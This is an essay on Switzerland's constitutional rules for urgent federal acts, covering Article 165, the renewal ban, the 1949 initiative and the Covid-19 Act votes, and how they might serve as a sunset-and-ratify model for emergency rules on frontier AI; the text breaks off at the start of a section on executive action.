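# Swiss popular votes on urgent laws as a model for temporary emergency rules on frontier AI

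## How the Swiss rule on urgent laws works

Swiss citizens can ordinarily demand a popular vote to stop a federal law before it takes effect. But under Article 165 of the Swiss constitution, parliament may put an urgent law into force at once, and any popular vote takes place while the law is in force. An urgent law that has no basis in the constitution and is meant to last more than a year lapses one year after its adoption unless the people and the cantons have approved it by then.

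Could emergency rules on frontier AI work the same way? *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and their development. An *emergency AI rule* is a binding restriction on developing, releasing or using frontier AI that a state adopts faster than ordinary lawmaking allows. After a serious accident, for instance, a state might order developers to stop training models above a certain size. Such an order is of little use if it comes late, so the state will have to issue it with little evidence and little public debate.

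A *sunset-and-ratify* design addresses that difficulty by splitting the decision in two. The rule takes effect at once, then ends on a set date unless a popular vote approves it. This is similar to the more familiar *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless someone, usually the legislature, renews it. The alternatives are to leave emergencies to the executive or to pass rules with no expiry date. For any rule that can expire, the *default on lapse* matters a good deal. This is the legal situation that applies once the rule has ended without approval. If an AI rule lapsed, developers would normally regain whatever freedom they had before.

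### Chambers, cantons and two kinds of referendum

The Swiss parliament, the Federal Assembly, has two chambers of equal standing, and a bill becomes law only if both pass it. According to the constitution, as printed in the Swiss Parliament's *Manual* (2024), the National Council has 200 seats, divided among the cantons by population. The Council of States has 46 members, two from each of twenty cantons and one from each of the other six.

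Switzerland is a federation of 26 member states, called cantons. Under Article 3 of the federal constitution, the cantons are sovereign wherever the constitution does not limit them, so the federation may legislate only on subjects that the constitution assigns to it. The provision that assigns the subject of a federal law is the law's *constitutional basis*. Some provisions are quite specific, such as those on unemployment insurance (Article 114), communicable diseases (Article 118) and the genetic material of animals and plants (Article 120). If no provision assigns a subject to the federation, it belongs to the cantons, and the constitution would have to be amended before parliament could pass an ordinary federal law on it.

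A *mandatory referendum* is a popular vote that the authorities must hold even if no one collects signatures for it. Every constitutional amendment requires one and passes only with a *double majority*, meaning a majority of those voting nationwide and a majority of the cantons. The popular result in each canton decides that canton's vote. Six cantons have half a vote each, which makes 23 cantonal votes in all, so a majority is 12. Ordinary federal laws are subject to an *optional referendum*, which takes place only if 50,000 voters or eight cantons request it within 100 days of the law's official publication. The law then needs only a majority of those voting nationwide.

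These votes matter all the more because of Article 190 of the constitution. It requires the courts to "apply the federal acts and international law", even when a federal act conflicts with the constitution. A company hit by a hasty emergency law therefore could not ask a Swiss court to strike down a federal act as unconstitutional, as it could in the United States or Germany. The traditional justification is that citizens can review any federal law themselves by demanding a vote.

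A popular vote is a rough substitute for a court's judgment on whether a law is constitutional. Voters accept or reject a whole act for any reason, and a majority may be content with a law that breaches the constitution. The substitution makes most sense for urgent laws without a constitutional basis, because these need a double majority of the people and the cantons, which is also the majority needed to amend the constitution. When the people and cantons approve such a law, they temporarily give the federation a power that they could also have given it permanently.

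### Articles 165, 140 and 141, clause by clause

The official English translation uses the term "emergency federal acts". "Urgent federal act" is closer to the German and distinguishes these laws from the government's own emergency orders, which follow different rules.

Article 165(1) sets three conditions. The law must be one whose entry into force cannot wait, a majority of all the members of each chamber must declare it urgent, and parliament must limit its duration. An ordinary bill needs only a majority of those voting, provided that more than half of the members are present, so in theory 51 votes can carry a bill in the National Council. A declaration of urgency needs 101 votes there and 24 in the Council of States, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no.

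The chambers of parliament debate an urgent act as they do any other and declare it urgent only afterwards, according to Sahlfeld (2022), a lawyer at the Federal Office of Justice, in *Wie streng ist das Erneuerungsverbot in Artikel 165 Absatz 4 BV auszulegen?*. The presidents of the chambers can speed up the business. Under the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act on the Consultation Procedure*, the government may also skip the round of comments from cantons, parties and interest groups that usually precedes a bill. Above all, the act can take effect without waiting for the 100 days allowed for collecting signatures, or for a vote. Sahlfeld estimates that the ordinary route, with consultation and debate, takes at least about two years. An urgent act normally takes effect the day after its adoption, the date used in the model clauses of the Schweizerische Bundeskanzlei's *Referendumsklausel*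 (2023), the Federal Chancellery's drafting rules for referendum clauses.

Under Article 165(2), if somebody demands a vote on an urgent act that has a constitutional basis, the act lapses one year after parliament adopted it unless the people approve it within that year. Article 141(1)(b) allows the usual 50,000 voters or eight cantons to demand this vote, but only on urgent acts that last more than a year.

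Article 165(3) applies to urgent acts without a constitutional basis. If such an act is to last more than a year, Article 140(1)(c) requires a vote of the people and the cantons within one year of its adoption, even if nobody requests one. The act lapses at the end of that year unless a majority of voters and a majority of cantons approve it. In both cases the vote is a *retroactive referendum*, meaning a vote on a law that is already in force and that ends if voters reject it.

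Article 165(4), finally, is the *renewal ban*: parliament may not renew an urgent act that failed to win approval in a popular vote.

The vote has to take place within a year of the day the act is adopted, which comes before the act takes effect. People commonly misread the rule as placing the vote after the year is over, as if the law first ran for a twelve-month trial. This is partly due to the English translation, in which the act is "repealed one year after being passed" unless voters have approved it "in the mean-time". The German text is clearer and, unlike the English, has legal force. *Dringliche Bundesgesetze*, by Feller, Theler and Steiner, quotes it: the act "tritt ... ausser Kraft" (ceases to be in force) if approval does not come "innerhalb dieser Frist" (within this period), so parliament does not have to repeal anything.

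An urgent law that voters reject stays in force until one year after parliament adopted it, then lapses automatically. *Referenden zu dringlich erklärten Bundesgesetzen und Verhältnis zum Erneuerungsverbot gemäss Artikel 165* (2024), a report by Switzerland's seven-member government, the Federal Council (Bundesrat), confirms this. Some constitutional scholars think that parliament could end the law sooner, but only by passing a separate act of repeal, which would itself be open to an optional referendum.

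### One law on three tracks

These clauses create three tracks, and the Federal Chancellery has a model clause for each. A law's track depends on whether it has a constitutional basis and whether it is meant to last longer than a year.

In an invented example, parliament adopts a law on 1 March 2027 that bans training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. Parliament declares the law urgent, and it takes effect on 2 March. Official publication follows on 9 March, so the 100 days for collecting signatures run until 17 June. In the two longer versions, the law ends on 31 December 2029.

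| Version of the law | Vote | Outcome if approved | Outcome if not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional basis, longer than a year | Only if 50,000 voters or eight cantons ask by 17 June 2027; simple majority | In force until 31 December 2029 | Lapses on 1 March 2028 |
| No constitutional basis, longer than a year | Always, by 1 March 2028; double majority | In force until 31 December 2029 | Lapses on 1 March 2028 |
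| One year or less, with or without a basis | None | No approval needed | Ends on its own end date, 1 March 2028 at the latest |

Suppose the ballot takes place on 26 September 2027, and 54 per cent of voters but only 11 of the 23 cantonal votes are in favour. The training ban then stays in force until the end of 2029 if it has a constitutional basis, but otherwise lapses on 1 March 2028 because it also needed a majority of the cantonal votes. If most voters say no, the ban still binds developers for another five months, whether or not it has a constitutional basis.

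The two longer versions differ most when no one gathers signatures. A law with a constitutional basis then runs to its end date without a vote, while a law without one still lapses unless voters approve it. Only this mandatory track is sunset-and-ratify in the full sense. The optional track is closer to a veto that citizens can choose to use.

The short track looks like a loophole, because parliament could pass an urgent act lasting eleven months without a popular vote, even on a subject that the constitution leaves to the cantons. It has used the track for an act without a constitutional basis. Sahlfeld cites a modest pandemic change to the Parliament Act, in force from 11 December 2020 to 1 October 2021, which covered taking part in National Council votes and interrupting or postponing sessions. The worry is that parliament might pass several such acts in a row. According to the Bundesrat,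 most scholars regard urgent acts of less than a year as renewable. Sahlfeld sides with those who would require either that the renewal go through the ordinary procedure or that a referendum become available once the combined duration passes one year. The constitution's text contains neither condition, and a country that copied the Swiss rule would do well to add one.

One weakness is that parliament itself decides in the first instance whether a law has a constitutional basis, when it writes the referendum clause, and Article 190 leaves the courts little room to correct it. In September 2022 parliament passed an urgent act to speed up large solar plants for winter electricity, by 165 votes to 14 in the National Council and 39 to none in the Council of States. Critics had questioned both its constitutionality and its urgency, but parliament made it subject to the optional referendum, which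 avoided a compulsory vote and the double majority. Sahlfeld mentions commentators who can imagine a court refusing to apply a federal act that parliament had wrongly withheld from a referendum, but that remains a scholarly suggestion.

Parliament must set an end date for every urgent act, and approval by the voters only lets the act run until that date. The constitution sets no maximum duration. The Schweizerische Bundeskanzlei's model clauses leave the end date blank for the two longer tracks and cap it at one year after adoption for the short one. If the act has changed other laws, its drafters add a sentence that cancels all those changes on the end date, so the older law applies again by default.

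Parliament can extend an urgent act that has a constitutional basis if voters approved it or nobody challenged it, as it did with parts of the Covid-19 Act. In the Bundesrat's view, Parliament cannot extend an act that lacks such a basis. Prolonging it requires an ordinary constitutional amendment, with another mandatory referendum and another double majority. An urgent AI rule adopted without a constitutional basis would therefore lapse on its end date unless the constitution had been amended by then to cover the subject.

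### What the renewal ban forbids

Under Article 165(4), an urgent law that is rejected in the retroactive referendum "may not be renewed". Without this ban, parliament could lose the vote, pass the same act again as urgent the following week, and gain another year. The ban applies only to the urgent procedure. In its 1996 message on the new constitution, the Bundesrat took the view that parliament may re-enact the content as an ordinary law, and legal scholars agree. Parliament can start an ordinary bill the day after a defeat, provided that the bill has a constitutional basis, and citizens can then demand a vote before the law takes effect.

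Nobody has yet had to apply the ban, so its limits have been argued only from hypothetical cases. Following the legal literature, the Bundesrat asks whether the new urgent act has the same content as the rejected one, or content comparable in its essential aspects. Small changes are not enough to avoid the ban, and it applies whatever the voters' reasons were. If voters rejected a package of thirty articles because of one, parliament still may not re-enact the other twenty-nine as an urgent act. Sahlfeld defends this by arguing that the reasons behind a vote always remain speculative, even with opinion surveys.

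The phrase "comparable in its essential aspects" still leaves much open to dispute, as Sahlfeld's pension example shows. In it, the state pension fund runs badly short of money, and parliament urgently raises the pension age to 70. Voters reject the change. Parliament then considers replacing it with another urgent act, which would either set the pension age at 68 or let people draw a pension after a fixed number of working years.

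Sahlfeld would allow the working-years rule because it is a different mechanism, though parliament would have to check whether it burdens the various groups of the population much as the age of 70 did. The age of 68 is a harder case because it is a milder version of the same mechanism. Sahlfeld judges it by its effect. Voters refused to draw their pensions five years later, so parliament may not impose those five years again, but it may propose three and risk a second defeat. She concedes that the result is an unsatisfying game of ping-pong between parliament and people. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that small changes do not escape the ban. Neither Sahlfeld nor the Bundesrat specifies where between 70 and 68 a forbidden repetition becomes a permitted compromise.

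Her second example leads to a stricter result. Suppose voters had rejected the solar act of 2022, and parliament had then passed an urgent act for large hydroelectric reservoirs that waived the same planning duties and gave power supply the same priority over other interests. The technology, the regions and most of the people affected would be different. Sahlfeld would still apply the ban, because voters would have rejected the way the solar act weighed electricity against nature and landscape, and the new act would repeat it.

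In the hypothetical training ban, raising the threshold of computing power would correspond to the pension age of 68. Restricting release instead of training would be more like the working-years rule. An urgent act that only moved the same ban from one kind of computer chip to another would probably fail, as the reservoir example would.

The Bundesrat accepts that an obvious and fundamental change in circumstances after the vote may also permit a new urgent act, even with the same wording. Its example is financial aid that parliament first granted because of the pandemic and now wants to grant because of a flood. The mere continuation of a crisis is not enough. Sahlfeld thinks new variants of a virus would not have lifted the ban, but evidence that most surviving patients needed long-term care would have. In her view, the new facts must threaten the same interests more severely, or threaten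 new ones, in a way that parliament did not foresee at its final vote or had dismissed as unlikely.

This formula would be hard to apply to AI. New models arrive every few months, and people could disagree about whether each is a mere variant or a new danger. Warnings also tend to be on record in advance. A legislature that had debated a danger when adopting its first rule could hardly call that danger unforeseen later, unless it had dismissed it as unlikely.

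How long the ban lasts is also unsettled. Sahlfeld proposes at least two years, roughly the time an ordinary law would have taken, or less if a parliamentary election comes first, since a newly elected parliament should not be bound by its predecessor's defeat. The Bundesrat acknowledges that some scholars would let the ban weaken over time, but it considers a fixed period problematic because crises differ too much. Several commentators would also apply the ban to acts that never reach the ballot, for instance because parliament withdraws them before a vote it expects to lose, but others disagree.

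If parliament renewed a rejected act as urgent anyway, Article 190 would generally oblige the courts to apply it. Sahlfeld leaves open whether they could make an exception. She thinks the problem is manageable for renewals of more than a year, since voters could reject the new act in another referendum. Shorter acts again lack this check, which is a particular problem if parliament passes several in a row.

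She expects the ban to have most of its effect before any vote is held. Sponsors who know that a defeat would block the urgent route will look for a compromise that all its parties and their supporters would hate to lose. That discourages divisive urgent bills. It also gives sponsors a reason to add popular benefits to an act, so that voters cannot reject the part they dislike without losing the rest.

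### When parliament amends the act before the vote

In a fast-moving emergency, a law is usually amended within a year. The Covid-19 Act, for example, went through two urgent revisions before its first vote. Voters formally decide only on the original version of the act, which raises the question of what happens to the later changes if they reject it.

The Bundesrat considered three options for amendments whose original act lapses. First, all the amendments might lapse with it. This rule is clear, but it removes provisions on which nobody voted. Second, they might all survive, which would leave rules without the definitions, purpose or end date that the original act supplied. The Bundesrat regards this option as largely theoretical. Third, amendments that only adjust the original text might lapse, while those on a separate subject stay in force. For example, a longer deadline in an existing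 article would lapse, but an entirely new scheme of vaccination certificates might remain.

No general rule settles the choice. The Bundesrat advises dividing an emergency package into several smaller acts, each open to its own referendum, and stating in every urgent amendment what happens to it if voters reject the parent act. If necessary, that statement can revive parts of the rejected act, such as its title and definitions, to provide a framework for the surviving provisions. The Bundesrat calls this a "phoenix clause" and says nobody appears to have drafted one so far.

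It also warns that Parliament could use amendments tactically, adding attractive provisions shortly before the ballot so that voters would lose more by rejecting the law. After a defeat, Parliament could re-enact those provisions as urgent, arguing that voters never rejected them. The Bundesrat considers evading the ban this way unlawful. In its view, an amendment may not remain in force after the act is rejected if it matches one of the act's provisions in substance. For instance, Parliament could not use an urgent amendment to extend a one-year subsidy to two years and then declare that the longer version still applies after voters reject the act. The problem would be acute with AI, where a rule could easily need new thresholds and definitions within six months.

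### Emergency ordinances of the government

Parliament must be able to meet and agree before it can pass an urgent act. The Bundesrat can act faster under Article 185(3) of the constitution, which lets it issue ordinances without a prior law or a vote in parliament to counter existing or imminent threats of serious disruption to public order or to internal or external security. It must limit how long these ordinances last, but they can be in force within hours. In a sudden AI emergency, the Bundesrat would probably issue an ordinance first, and parliament would pass an urgent act later.

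The main limit on these ordinances is a six-month rule in the Swiss Confederation's *Government and Administration Organisation Act* (1997). An ordinance lapses six months after taking effect unless the Bundesrat has by then sent parliament a bill to give its content a basis in statute. If the bill arrives in time, the ordinance stays in force until its own end date, until parliament rejects the bill, or until the replacement takes effect. The replacement may also be an ordinance of parliament itself, which can last three years at most under the same act. This version of the rule dates from May 2011. The rules are looser for ordinances under Article 184(3), which protect the country's interests in foreign relations. These can last up to four years, with one extension, and the six-month deadline for a bill starts only with the extension.

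Courts have more say over government ordinances than over urgent acts. Article 190 obliges them to apply federal acts and international law, but an ordinance is neither, so they can examine whether it complies with the constitution. Voters have no direct say until parliament turns the ordinance into a law, often through an urgent act, as it did with the Covid-19 Act.

The renewal ban also does not bind the government, because Article 165(4) concerns urgent federal acts, which parliament passes. As Sahlfeld observes, nothing in the constitution forbids the Bundesrat to order by ordinance the same measure that voters have just rejected as an urgent act, if it judges that the situation calls for it. The conditions of Article 185(3) would still apply, including the threat of serious disruption. Within six months the Bundesrat would have to submit a bill to parliament, which the ban does bind.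 If the bill's content matched the rejected act, parliament could not pass it as urgent and would have to use the ordinary procedure, which takes about two years. On a plain reading of the six-month rule, the ordinance could remain in force for much of that time, provided that its own end date was late enough and parliament did not vote the bill down. A government that did this after losing a popular vote would suffer serious political damage, but the renewal ban would not prevent it.

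## Why Swiss voters imposed the rule and how they have used it

Swiss voters put the core of this rule into the constitution in September 1949. The government, parliament and the large national parties had all advised them to vote no, but 50.7 per cent voted yes. For the previous thirty years, the authorities had been using emergency law to keep measures off the ballot.

### The clause of 1874

The constitution of 1874 introduced the optional referendum. According to the Schweizer Parlament, 30,000 voters or eight cantons could demand a vote on a federal law or a generally binding federal decree, unless the decree was urgent. Generally binding decrees were a second form of legislation alongside laws, and today's urgent federal acts descend from the urgent ones.

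The constitution did not define "urgent", so parliament could declare any decree urgent by a simple majority. Nobody could then demand a popular vote on the decree, before or after it took effect. Rielle (2010), in *Umstrittene Dringlichkeitspraxis bleibt bestehen*, counts 151 urgent decrees between 1919 and 1939. Parliament passed 92 of them from 1929 through 1933, about one every three weeks.

Most of the decrees were economic. They covered fiscal measures, protection for farmers and domestic producers, aid for industry, and unemployment. The crisis was real, and the authorities feared that it would drive people towards extremist groups. But business associations and trade unions helped shape many of the decrees, and parliament knew that many violated the constitution's guarantee of free trade and commerce. Sahlfeld recalls that the constitutional lawyer Zaccaria Giacometti was already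 speaking of a parliamentary dictatorship in 1937.

The government took years to admit how loosely parliament had used the word "urgent". In *Rückkehr zur direkten Demokratie* (1948), the record of a National Council debate, the committee's rapporteur, Häberlin, read out two government statements. In 1938 the government allowed that there might have been a few isolated lapses. In 1948 it conceded that some of the crisis decrees could have waited for the referendum period, and even for a vote. It added that the authorities had sometimes put off a measure until it could no longer wait. A stricter definition of urgency alone would not have solved the problem, because a government that can make a measure urgent by delaying it can meet almost any definition.

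Public anger over the decrees produced five popular initiatives, which are constitutional amendments that citizens can bring to a vote by collecting signatures. The Communist Party's came first, in February 1938. It would have abolished the urgency clause but let three quarters of the members present in parliament exempt laws "in the interest of the working people" from the referendum. Even newspapers that accepted the complaint about the decrees disliked this proposal. It won 15.2 per cent of the vote, and every canton rejected it.

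A cross-party alliance that included the Social Democrats and the trade unions had more success. Its initiative, with over 300,000 signatures, defined urgent decrees as those whose entry into force could not wait. It also required a two-thirds majority in each chamber and capped the decrees at three years. The government's counter-proposal kept the definition but required only a majority of all members instead of two thirds, and allowed a time limit of any length. The alliance withdrew its initiative in favour of the counter-proposal. According to *Ein kleiner Schritt zurück zur direkten Demokratie* (Rielle, 2010), 69.1 per cent of voters approved the counter-proposal in January 1939.

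The conditions for urgency in today's Article 165(1) therefore date from 1939. The amendment still gave citizens no vote on urgent decrees and expressly barred them from demanding one.

### The initiative of 1949

Seven months later, on the eve of the Second World War, parliament gave the Bundesrat sweeping powers to legislate by itself. Voters could not challenge the Bundesrat's decrees by referendum either. In 1945 parliament cut back these powers but left many in place.

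In July 1946 the Ligue Vaudoise, a right-wing, pro-business group from French-speaking Switzerland, submitted two initiatives "for a return to direct democracy". The first dealt with urgent decrees, the second with the government's wartime powers. The Bundesrat shelved both, saying that similar proposals had failed before the war and that it could not say when it would get to them. It did not report on the first until February 1948, after parliament had intervened. The National Council then voted 110 to 13 against the initiative, and the Council of States 19 to 1 (Rielle 2010, *Erfolgreiche Initiative setzt den Dringlichkeitskompetenzen des Parlaments Grenzen*). A proposal to draft a milder alternative failed in the Council of States by 18 votes to 17.

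The initiative kept the 1939 conditions and added the renewal ban and what are now paragraphs 2 and 3 of Article 165. In the text that the Bundesrat published with the official result, these additions are worded much as they are today.

Häberlin, speaking for the committee majority that sided with the government, thought that a referendum was incompatible with an urgent decree. In his view, a vote on a decree already in force would cause difficulties that could be avoided only by suspending the decree until the vote, and a decree that could wait that long was not urgent.

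He objected to the mandatory vote for a different reason. He argued that voters' approval could not make an unconstitutional decree constitutional, that only an amendment could do so, and that one year was far too short to prepare and pass one. The initiative avoided this difficulty by treating approval by the people and the cantons as sufficient. Parliament needs an amendment only to extend the act beyond its end date, and may have several years to prepare one.

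Häberlin mainly argued that nobody can write rules for true emergencies. He quoted the jurist Burckhardt, who held that when the existence of the state is at stake, a government does what necessity demands and answers for it. Burckhardt thought it pointless and dangerous to lay down principles in advance. Häberlin added that parliament had behaved well since 1939, passing only 22 urgent decrees, 15 of which had already expired. This record was weaker evidence than it seemed because, as he acknowledged, the Bundesrat had done much of the work under its wartime powers instead.

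De Coulon, speaking for the committee's minority, replied that urgency should only save time and was no reason to exclude a later vote, especially on a measure meant to last for years. He agreed that the paragraph on decrees without a constitutional basis was badly drafted, and would have preferred an alternative text from the government.

In the campaign, the Free Democrats opposed the rule, saying that emergency law by its nature could not be regulated. The farmers' association feared that demagogues could easily paralyse government and parliament, and the trade unions feared for recent social reforms. Supporters answered that the Bundesrat had abused its powers to favour particular industries at the expense of consumer cooperatives and others. They said that the army had demobilised and the civil authorities should now do the same.

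Many regional party branches broke with their national leaderships. All the French-speaking cantons voted yes, but so did ten German-speaking ones. Appenzell Ausserrhoden, one of those ten, had the highest yes share in the country, at 71.7 per cent. The initiative was only the seventh to succeed since 1891, and no other succeeded for the next 32 years.

### The voting record

The farmers' fear of paralysis has not come true. Schmid and Herzog's *Dringliche Gesetzgebung auf dem Prüfstand* (2021) counts 19 votes on urgent measures from September 1949 to June 2021. Voters rejected one of them (5.3 per cent), compared with 52 of the 148 measures that opponents challenged by optional referendum in the same period (35.1 per cent). Voters approved two more urgent measures, in November 2021 and June 2023, and by then had rejected one of 21, or 4.8 per cent.

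These figures combine mandatory and optional votes. The mandatory ones all took place between 1965 and 1976, when parliament was fighting inflation with measures for which the federation had no constitutional power. In February 1965 voters approved one decree restricting credit and another restricting construction. In June 1972 they approved two more, on the construction market and the protection of the currency. They approved four in December 1973, on credit, construction, tax depreciation, and the surveillance of prices, wages and profits. Another currency decree passed in June 1975, followed by one decree on monetary policy and one on price surveillance in December 1976. All eleven passed, with roughly 55 to 88 per cent in favour.

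Parliament has not used the mandatory track since. Sahlfeld wrote in 2022 that she knew only of acts without a constitutional basis that parliament had limited to less than a year, such as the pandemic change to the Parliament Act. She must have meant acts under the 1999 constitution, because the decrees of the 1960s and 1970s lasted longer. Parliament probably needs the track less because the constitution now covers many more subjects, including economic policy.

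The one defeat came on the optional track, on 28 September 1997. Dubach's *Souverän lehnt weitere Kürzungen bei der Arbeitslosenversicherung hauchdünn ab* (2010) reports that the Bundesrat proposed savings for the 1997 budget in September 1996, including cuts to unemployment insurance that parliament passed as an urgent decree. The yes campaign's *Schluss mit der Schuldenwirtschaft!* (Schweizerisches Aktionskomitee "JA zu einer tragbaren Arbeitslosenversicherung", 1997) called the cuts moderate and pointed to a federal debt of 85 billion francs. The Sozialdemokratische Partei's *2x Nein am 28. September* replied that the "hard right" was making the unemployed pay for the crisis while a few people profited from rising share prices. Voters rejected the decree by 931,457 votes to 910,361, a margin of about 21,000 (Wisler, Marquis and Bergman, *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 28.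 September 1997*).

Sahlfeld nevertheless writes that nobody has ever had to decide whether the renewal ban blocked a new bill, "for lack of rejections". That reason is correct for the constitution of 1999, under which voters have approved every urgent act put to them up to June 2023. It overlooks the 1997 rejection, when the ban was already in the constitution. But parliament apparently never tried to bring back the cuts as an urgent measure, so the question did not arise then either.

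### Three votes on the Covid-19 Act

Parliament passed the Covid-19 Act on 25 September 2020, and it took effect the next day. The Bundesrat had been managing the pandemic by emergency ordinance since March, and the six-month rule required it to send parliament a bill to keep the ordinances in force. Because the act had a constitutional basis, it was subject to an optional referendum.

Most of the act's articles authorised the Bundesrat to make rules, in some cases departing from existing law, rather than setting rules for the public directly. Schmid and Herzog describe the act as having converted the emergency law of the spring into ordinary law in the autumn. They think parliament delegated far more than the constitution normally allows, although other scholars they cite saw no breach. Anyone voting on such an act is largely deciding how far to trust the government, since most of the actual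 rules are in ordinances that the government can change.

A group called the Friends of the Constitution collected the signatures for a referendum with almost no support from political parties. On 13 June 2021, 60.2 per cent of voters approved the act. Eight rural cantons rejected it, with about 60 per cent voting no in Schwyz and Appenzell Innerrhoden. Vaud, Geneva and Ticino approved it with around 70 per cent. Even if each of the eight rejecting cantons had counted as a full vote, the yes side would have won 15 of the 23 cantonal votes, so the act would also have passed if it had needed a majority of cantons as well as voters.

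By then the text on the ballot was out of date. Parliament had amended the act on 18 December 2020 and again on 19 March 2021, and each amendment took effect the next day. The booklet that voters received contained only the September 2020 version, so it left out the new compensation scheme for the cultural sector, the exemption from quarantine for vaccinated people, the provisions on contact tracing and the legal basis for the Covid certificate. Some voters complained about this to the Federal Supreme Court, but it declined to hear their complaints.

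It was also unclear what a no vote would do. The Bundesrat told voters that the whole act would lapse on 25 September 2021, along with its amendments, because the amendments depended on the original act for their purpose and duration. In *Referenden bei dringlich erklärten Bundesgesetzen*, Mägli (2022), a lawyer at the Federal Chancellery, defends this as the clearest solution. Several experts objected at the time that citizens could challenge each amendment separately, and that some could stand without the original act.

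In its March 2024 report, the Bundesrat also considered how the alternatives would have worked in this case. If every amendment had survived, one of them would have extended a relaxed rule on collecting signatures from referendums to initiatives, even though the rule itself no longer existed. If only the independent amendments had survived, the certificate might have remained in force, so opponents could have won the vote and still been left with the part of the law they attacked most fiercely.

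Schmid and Herzog add that when a court strikes down a clause, the rest of the law stands. In this case the law itself would have lapsed, and lawyers would have had to search for clauses that could stand without it. Schmid and Herzog would instead let everything lapse and allow parliament to re-enact as urgent any amendment, such as the exemption from quarantine, that differed enough from what voters had rejected.

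A no vote would also have ended financial aid that few people opposed. A parliamentary motion in March 2021 asked for a separate act on the aid, because the referendum mainly targeted the health measures and emergency rule in general. The Bundesrat replied that after a no vote, parliament could save individual provisions only through the ordinary procedure. Opponents of the health measures could therefore reject them only by also rejecting the aid, which probably raised the yes share, though nobody can say by how much.

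The Friends of the Constitution next challenged the March amendments. They and their allies collected 187,239 signatures in about three weeks, almost four times the number required. The Covid-19 Act helped them by temporarily letting campaigners submit signatures that local authorities had not yet certified. They warned of indirect compulsory vaccination, electronic mass surveillance and more power for the Bundesrat. The ballot question listed hardship cases, unemployment insurance, childcare, cultural workers and events, but not the certificate at the centre of the dispute. On 28 November 2021, 62 per cent of voters approved the amendments.

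Parliament changed the act again in June 2021, before this second vote. Mägli found that the new change affected only one of the contested provisions, which was due to expire at the end of the year anyway. A no vote would have ended the March amendments on 19 March 2022, including the legal basis for issuing certificates. Experts disagreed about what a no vote would mean for the use of certificates within Switzerland, because the rules on their use rested mainly on the Epidemics Act.

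In the third vote, on 18 June 2023, 61.9 per cent of voters approved an amendment that extended parts of the act until mid-2024.

An extension can also be timed so that a referendum has almost no effect. In the autumn of 2021 the Bundesrat proposed to extend many provisions to the end of 2022, and parliament was due to decide in December. Schmid and Herzog point out that if voters had rejected this extension, it would still have lasted a year after its adoption, only a few weeks less than planned. A defeat would at least have ruled out another urgent extension. Schmid and Herzog warn against letting such renewals become automatic, and want ordinary legislation to take over if a problem persists.

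### The solar law and a proposal for compulsory votes

Sahlfeld cites criticism of the urgent solar act of September 2022 from the Federal Office of Justice, which questioned whether it was constitutional, and from a scholar who questioned whether it was urgent. A large power plant takes years to build, so it is hard to see why the law could not wait until the referendum period had ended. Parliament had made the act subject to an optional referendum, but nobody forced a vote.

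According to the legal database Omnilex, some citizens asked a court to annul the act or, failing that, to strike out the declaration of urgency and order a mandatory referendum. The Schweizerische Gesellschaft für Parlamentsfragen's *Jahresversammlung der SGP 2023 im Appenzellerland* (2023) contains the minutes of a panel of legislators who discussed such challenges. National Councillor Beat Flach said that a constitutional complaint might have brought the project down if Swiss law had allowed one. Daniel Fässler, a member of the Council of States, preferred to leave such questions to parliament. He disliked the idea of five federal judges overruling its judgment, perhaps by a narrow majority.

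A parliamentary initiative that Reimann submitted in 2023 (number 23.424) would have removed the choice of procedure by making every urgent act lapse 100 days after its adoption unless the people and the cantons had approved it by then. On 2 February 2024, the responsible committee of the National Council recommended that parliament not pursue it.

This deadline would have been tight during the pandemic. The first vote on the Covid-19 Act took place 261 days after parliament passed it, and the second 254 days after the March amendments. Under Reimann's rule, the original act would have lapsed on 3 January 2021, in the middle of the winter wave, unless the authorities had held a nationwide vote in the autumn. A compulsory vote removes the need to collect signatures, which takes up much of the normal interval. But the authorities would still have had to print and distribute the ballot papers,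 and citizens to debate the act, in about three months.

### Why urgent laws usually win

Sahlfeld reports two explanations for the high approval rate. People tend to accept what has already been done, and they accept a law more readily if it will expire anyway. A third possible explanation is that parliament finds a compromise first, partly because sponsors fear the renewal ban.

The first explanation is plausible, since voters have usually lived with an urgent law for months before they vote on it, and ending it would itself be a change. But the 1997 cuts were also in force before the vote, and voters rejected them. Experience with a law can turn people against it, particularly if it has cost them money. The yes share in the three Covid votes stayed within a range of two percentage points, although the pandemic changed greatly between 2021 and 2023. That suggests a stable division over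 pandemic policy as a whole, and Schmid and Herzog describe the second referendum as resembling a plebiscite on that policy.

It is hard to test whether their limited life helps urgent laws win popular votes, because every urgent act has an end date, including the one that failed. A fair test would compare them with ordinary laws that also expire. "Temporary" can also mean several years. Mägli notes that in practice parliament limits urgent acts to at most five or six years.

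Prior agreement among the parties fits the cases better. Almost no party opposed the Covid-19 Act in June 2021, whereas the Social Democrats, a governing party, fought the cuts of 1997. The canton of Basel-Stadt is another example. Its parliament needs a two-thirds majority to put a law into force urgently, and the law lapses if voters reject it or if a requested vote does not take place within a year. David Jenny, who presided over that parliament in 2021, told the panel that parties from the Swiss People's Party to the far left had agreed on the urgent Covid measures. Nobody tried to start a referendum against them. But agreement among the parties cannot be the whole explanation either. The Swiss People's Party, the largest in the country, recommended a no vote in November 2021, yet the yes share was slightly higher than in June.

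The gap between 5 and 35 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, because the 35 per cent covers only measures that somebody had challenged, while most votes on urgent measures were mandatory and took place whether or not anyone objected. Excluding the eleven mandatory votes leaves ten up to June 2023, with one rejection. If urgent laws failed as often as other challenged laws, ten votes would produce one rejection or none about 8 or 9 times in 100. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but ten votes are too few to rule it out.

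These ten are not a random sample either. Parliament passed 35 urgent acts between December 1995 and March 2007, and only a few of them came to a vote. Opponents decide which laws to challenge, and they often have less to gain from challenging an urgent one. If they had won in June 2021, the Covid-19 Act would have ended in late September, but many of its provisions were due to expire in December anyway. Parties and large associations may save their money for laws they can stop before they take effect. If so, urgent laws would face weaker opponents and win more often, even if voters judged them like any other law.

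## The case for leaving AI emergencies to the executive

In June 2026 the US government restricted the newest models of Anthropic and OpenAI without a vote in Congress or a published rule. It sent one company a letter and made a request to the other. Conner, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), describes the outcome as a "de facto" licensing system, in which companies need the government's consent in practice although no law requires it. The United States has so far made its emergency AI rules this way, and there are serious arguments for doing so.

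### Three measures in one month

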